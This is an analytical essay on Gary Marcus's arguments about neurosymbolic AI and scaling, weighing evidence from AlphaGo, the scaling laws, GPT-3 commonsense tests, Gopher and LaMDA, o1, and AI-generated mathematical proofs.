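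Marcus called the Noema essay a "monumental concession" in which LeCun acknowledged that hybrid AI was inevitable. LeCun's tone had changed since 2018, when he dismissed Marcus's defence of hybrids as "mostly wrong". But the essay accepts only that an intelligent system must be able to use symbols, and it describes the goal of deep learning as symbol-using behaviour rather than symbol manipulation inside the machine. LeCun had already endorsed much the same aim in the Turing lecture a year earlier.

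Without these misreadings, Marcus and LeCun disagree less than their tone suggests. Both thought that scaling was not enough and that AI needed common sense and a model of the world. Marcus identified the main difference as how much structure and existing knowledge engineers should build in. Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment favours LeCun on this point, because a standard network learned to recombine words systematically through training alone. But the network failed completely on longer sequences, which partly supports Marcus.

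### AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and NetHack

Marcus could also point to successful hybrids. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, is a hybrid by almost any definition. It uses neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. A conventional search program then builds a tree of possible continuations and uses these estimates to choose a move. Marcus noted that the networks play less well without the search.

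It is weaker evidence about general intelligence. Marcus himself warned in the same paper against drawing broad lessons from games, because their rules are fixed and complete, while common sense has to cope with an open-ended world. He was criticising researchers who took success at games as proof that learning needs little built-in knowledge, but the warning applies equally to tree search. A Go program can work out exactly what position each move leads to, which nobody can do for a conversation or a busy street.

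AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to classify. Nautilus presents it as a hybrid because its designers carefully constructed how it represents the three-dimensional structure of molecules. This is good evidence for building in what scientists already know. But representing geometry is not the same as applying explicit rules to variables, and DeepMind trained the system end to end as one network. It is not a hybrid by Browning and LeCun's definition, which requires a symbolic component that gradient-based training cannot pass through.

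The third example is the 2021 NetHack Challenge, which Facebook researchers helped to launch. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which players collect items, fight monsters and search for an amulet. The best symbolic program beat the best neural entry by about three to one. Marcus suspected that the symbolic program won because the game generates a new dungeon each time, so a player can't rely on memorised layouts and has to understand how objects and creatures relate to one another.

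The result has another plausible explanation. Programmers can write what they know about the game directly into a symbolic program, whereas a network that learns by playing has to discover it. The winning program may therefore have benefited as much from human expertise as from its use of symbols. The winner was also a purely symbolic system, so its victory shows a weakness in the neural agents of 2021 but does not directly support combining the two approaches.

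### Code, tools and proof checkers

Language models now write and run programs, call calculators and submit proofs to checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. Marcus thinks this vindicates his proposal. He is right by his own definition, because he counted any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid, and the Python programs that models run bind variables to values as school algebra does.

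He had made a similar point about an OpenAI system that solved a Rubik's cube with a robotic hand. A neural network controlled the hand, but a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. Marcus observed that OpenAI's paper used the word "neural" 13 times but never "hybrid" or "symbolic".

Defenders of deep learning can reply that a language model with tools is a different kind of system. OpenAI's engineers decided to have an algorithm solve the cube, whereas a language model has learned when a program would help and what that program should do, and the computer only runs it. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a faulty step, but the model still has to find the argument, as it did in the mathematical proofs of 2026. On this view, the network does the reasoning and uses symbols as people use pencil and paper, which fits Hinton's idea that symbols belong to the external world.

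Checkers can also help train a network. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, discusses how language models improve when people rate their answers. LeCun notes that when the answers are programs or proofs, a computer can run or check them, so the system can rate itself without a person. If a model trained this way later worked without the checker, a symbolic program would have helped make it reliable, but the model would not count as a hybrid under Marcus's distinction between how a system develops and how it operates, unless its internal workings turned out to be symbolic.

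The success of tools therefore supports a modest version of Marcus's third claim, that reliable AI benefits from symbols somewhere in the system. It offers much less support for his 2020 proposal, because a code interpreter doesn't give a language model the other things he called for: explicit knowledge, innate frameworks for time, space and causality, and cognitive models that a reasoning program could consult.

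### What a world model should contain

LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His criticism of language models now sounds much like Marcus's. He told Manyika that developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be unusual ones it was not trained on, and "then you get nonsense". The proofs of 2026 count against the broadest reading of this claim, since no training set contained them.

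LeCun objects more specifically that a pure language model produces its answer word by word, without searching for the best one. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and select among them, which he considers a primitive form of search. He would rather have a machine use a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation, to search for actions that lead to its goal. JEPA, his design for learning such models, learns an abstract representation of a video that leaves out unpredictable details, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The machine searches among the vectors that make up this representation rather than among words or symbols.

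Marcus welcomed the goal but doubted the method. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he pointed out that he had called for world models in 2020 under the name of cognitive models. But he insisted that they must contain explicit knowledge about time, space, causality, people and events, in a form that a reasoning program can retrieve directly. He described JEPA as another opaque neural network, and complained that several years of work on it at Meta had produced only a few unremarkable papers. Browning and LeCun had made much the same complaint about hybrids.

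## Whether larger models would overcome the failures

LeCun and Marcus both doubted that scaling would be enough for human-like intelligence. Other researchers thought that neural networks failed mostly because they were too small and had seen too little data, and that much larger ones would overcome many of the failures Marcus described.

### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. Those programs eventually lost to search and learning, two general methods that made better use of growing computing power. The essay therefore challenges Marcus's call for built-in knowledge more than it challenges the use of symbols, since the program that beat the world chess champion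 in 1997 relied on a huge symbolic search through possible moves.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the numbers. At OpenAI they trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on new text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. With enough data and training, it depends on the number of parameters, N, in a simple way:

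loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct fragment, so that probability typically rises from about 10% to about 14%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

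These returns were small but predictable. Similar laws held for data and computation, and details such as the number of layers hardly mattered, so a laboratory could estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying for it. The laws also implied that most of a growing budget should go into larger models rather than more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of GPT-3.

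GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss fell about as far as scaling laws predicted. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) admitted to having expected the loss curve to bend before then. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without having been designed to. Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple units and learning algorithms produce intelligence when given enough varied experience and computation.

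Gwern also conjectured that scale might overcome the weakness Marcus had found in small networks, because a network given enough data could eventually learn a rule instead of memorising more cases. With only a few sums to learn from, a network memorises them because that is easier than learning to add. It cannot memorise every sum on the internet, however, and with enough examples the simplest way to predict them all would be to learn addition.

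### Marcus's three objections

In a 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus argued that a model's loss can fall as it gets better at predicting words without the model understanding them any better. He said scaling laws were only observed trends that might end, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also thought the gains were already faltering on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

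Kaplan and colleagues had largely conceded the first two points. They had no solid theory of why the laws held and left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They also expected the trends to level off, because their equations contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. But they warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden gains in ability, so the loss curve alone could not prove Marcus right either.

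Within weeks of the essay, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on more text and beat a model four times its size. Marcus was right that the scaling laws were provisional, but this correction made scaling more effective.

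Marcus cited two papers for his third objection. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared six DeepMind models trained on the same amount of the same text. The largest, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) tested Google chatbots with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters.

| Measure | Effect of greater size, without other changes | Source |
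|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | More toxic replies to toxic prompts, but no increase without such prompts | Rae and colleagues |
| Truthfulness | From 23.0% to 29.5% correct, where guessing gives 22.6% | Rae and colleagues |
| Maths and logic | Little gain, and a decline on some tasks | Rae and colleagues |
| Common sense | Modest gains, partly because smaller models already did fairly well | Rae and colleagues |
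| Safety of replies | Little change | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Factual claims that sources support | Improvement, but still far behind people | Thoppilan and colleagues |

Marcus was right about maths and logic. Rae and colleagues also thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs on some tasks of this kind. He was wrong about truthfulness, at least on this paper's evidence. Several earlier families of models had become less truthful as they grew, but Gopher did better than its smaller relatives, and with ten worked examples in the prompt it reached 43.7%. Marcus also wrote that the Google paper found larger models more fluent but "no more trustworthy", which is roughly true of safety but not of factual support.

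Progress continued overall. Gopher beat the best smaller model in its family by more than 25% on 79 of 152 tasks and failed to beat it on only 16. Gopher scored 60% on a collection of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected that level between June 2022 and June 2023, but DeepMind reported it in December 2021.

The LaMDA paper also describes remedies. Google paid people to rate the chatbot's replies and trained the model to predict their ratings. The model could then write several candidate replies, discard those it rated unsafe and choose the best of the rest. The engineers also trained it to check facts in its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one draft, it wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, whose active years were over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced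 the claim with a mention of her work in Japanese flower arrangement.

With this training, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims, still well below the figure for people who could use the same tools. Size alone had not been enough, as Marcus said. But the improvement came from more training and access to tools, and the safety training helped larger models more than smaller ones.

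### Testing GPT-3 on common sense

Marcus and Davis preferred to test models with everyday situations. Their *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) presents six failures. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 stitched together variations on text it had seen and did not infer anything about the world. They wrote that more data made its language more fluent but did not make its intelligence trustworthy.

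The six came from a larger set, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. Of 157 continuations, they counted 71 as successes (45%), 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. In June 2022 they tried 80 prompts on a newer version. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes (50%), 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, which they called only a slight improvement.

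The totals are a poor measure of how good GPT-3 was. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They also tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well. They called the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the prompts to measure progress.

The comparison between the two years is also weak. The 157 tests covered only about 80 different prompts, most of which Summers-Stay ran at two settings. Even if all the tests were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so chance could easily explain the difference.

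Marcus and Davis also did all the grading, and their standard seems to have shifted. In 2020 they did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt. In 2022 they marked as flawed an answer that correctly said a theatregoer with a good view had sat behind someone short, but then repeated the whole sentence. They marked another as a failure because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup. They acknowledged that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that the totals mostly do not reflect.

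### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) had led Marcus to run the second round of tests with his post *My Bet*. He argued that Marcus's criticisms followed a cycle in which Marcus showed that a model failed at some simple task, a larger model succeeded a year or two later, and Marcus found harder tasks. Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 the six prompts from the 2020 article. It got four right, including the one about grape juice, and he gave it half credit for a fifth, about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right.

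Davis and Marcus objected that by choosing only earlier failures, Alexander could detect improvement but not deterioration. Their own set included an example of deterioration. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but said five in 2022. The objection is sound, especially since the model's answers vary from run to run, so some failures would turn into successes even without progress. The test also did not isolate the effect of size. OpenAI had trained the newer version to follow instructions, which could have helped as much as any increase in scale.

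But Alexander's argument did not depend on a precise score. He accepted that Marcus might be right about the limits of such models, and argued only that Marcus's examples could not show it, because later models kept getting them right. In a follow-up, he noted that GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned better, and that the human brain was, on a very rough estimate, a thousand times larger than GPT-3. He saw no reason to assume that improvement would stop before human level. He also suspected that minds have models of the world to varying degrees. A five-year-old he tested on Marcus's questions scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

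Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), granted that any given prompt was now more likely to get a correct answer. He put this down to more data about how people use words, and offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Instead he published forecasts with probabilities:

- 97% that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission.
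- 66% that by 2030 such a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old.
- 90% that the first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI) would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3.
- 66% that it would do so without a paradigm shift towards deliberately added neurosymbolic components, and 40% that it would need no further paradigm shift at all.

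The first forecast has come true, and the second looks likely to. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), Marcus wrote of "obvious and immense progress" on the first. The others depend on a system that most people would call AGI, and on whether newer training methods count as a paradigm shift.

### From GPT-4 to the proofs of 2026

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a forum post, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly. Commenters noted that the prompts were already online and probably in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is reassuring, though the test was very small. These prompts are now so well known that they are nearly useless as evidence about later models.

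Mathematics is a better test, because a model cannot have read the proof of an open problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which might be found by trying many cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described one of the proofs, that VP ≠ VNP, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with versions for the proof checker Lean.

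These proofs show that systems built on deep learning can reason well beyond their training text, but they don't show that size was the cause. The comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 and the Gopher experiments come closest to isolating the effect of scale. In the Gopher experiments, maths and logic benefited least from larger models.

Much of the later progress in these subjects came from another kind of training. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. The score of o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. By 2026 that time could extend to days. The Quantum Insider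 reported in November, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, that one research system found its proof on the third day of a run.

Proof checkers helped too. Companies keep the size and training of their strongest models secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much each factor contributed. But scaling in the narrow sense of 2020, with more parameters and more text, explains only part of the result. Scaling explains much more if it includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which also use more computation to produce better answers.

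Reliability has improved less evenly than peak ability. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's models can prove famous conjectures, but the company still cannot rely on them for a few hours of engineering work. Marcus and Davis had similarly complained of systems that impress in demonstrations and then fail in use.

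### The bet offered to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and, in an open letter on Substack, listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed at least three, but he never accepted the bet. Marcus's list is more specific than anything in the Nautilus essay.

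| In 2029, AI will not be able to … | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives | Undecided |
| read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | In doubt; models can take in whole novels, but the bet set no pass mark |
| work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | The safest of the five for Marcus |
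| reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description | In doubt; AI writes programs of this length, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
| turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Close to failing; AI has done this for major new proofs, though not for arbitrary ones |

Marcus first proposed the film test in 2014. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann for Communications of the ACM, he said that language models might get such questions "sort of right some of the time", but far less reliably than an average person. He wanted the test to use new films that were not in the training data. Without an agreed pass mark, though, both sides could claim to have won the film, novel and code tests.

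### Marcus's verdict on his essay

On the essay's second anniversary, in March 2024, Marcus reviewed it claim by claim and judged it "right on the money". He agreed that scaling had "undeniably helped" but thought it had solved none of the problems he had listed. He would change little except to soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. He judged his own claims leniently. For instance, he wrote that driverless cars had seen no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already charging passengers in San Francisco.

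Marcus later told Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay, that others had dismissed it, and that companies were now finding their largest training runs disappointing. But Kaplan and colleagues had used the phrase about scaling in 2020, and under their scaling law, returns diminish from the start. Marcus's case needed the stronger claim that models would fall short of the curve it predicted, or that moving along that curve would stop producing useful abilities.

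The best reply to Marcus is that the failures were overcome largely by the kind of method Sutton had recommended. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are general ways of using computation, and nobody had to write rules about grape juice or doorways. Marcus has since narrowed his claim to say that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. This version has held up well and is close to what the Gopher and LaMDA teams had already concluded about size, but it gives no reason to expect that deep learning as a whole would slow down.
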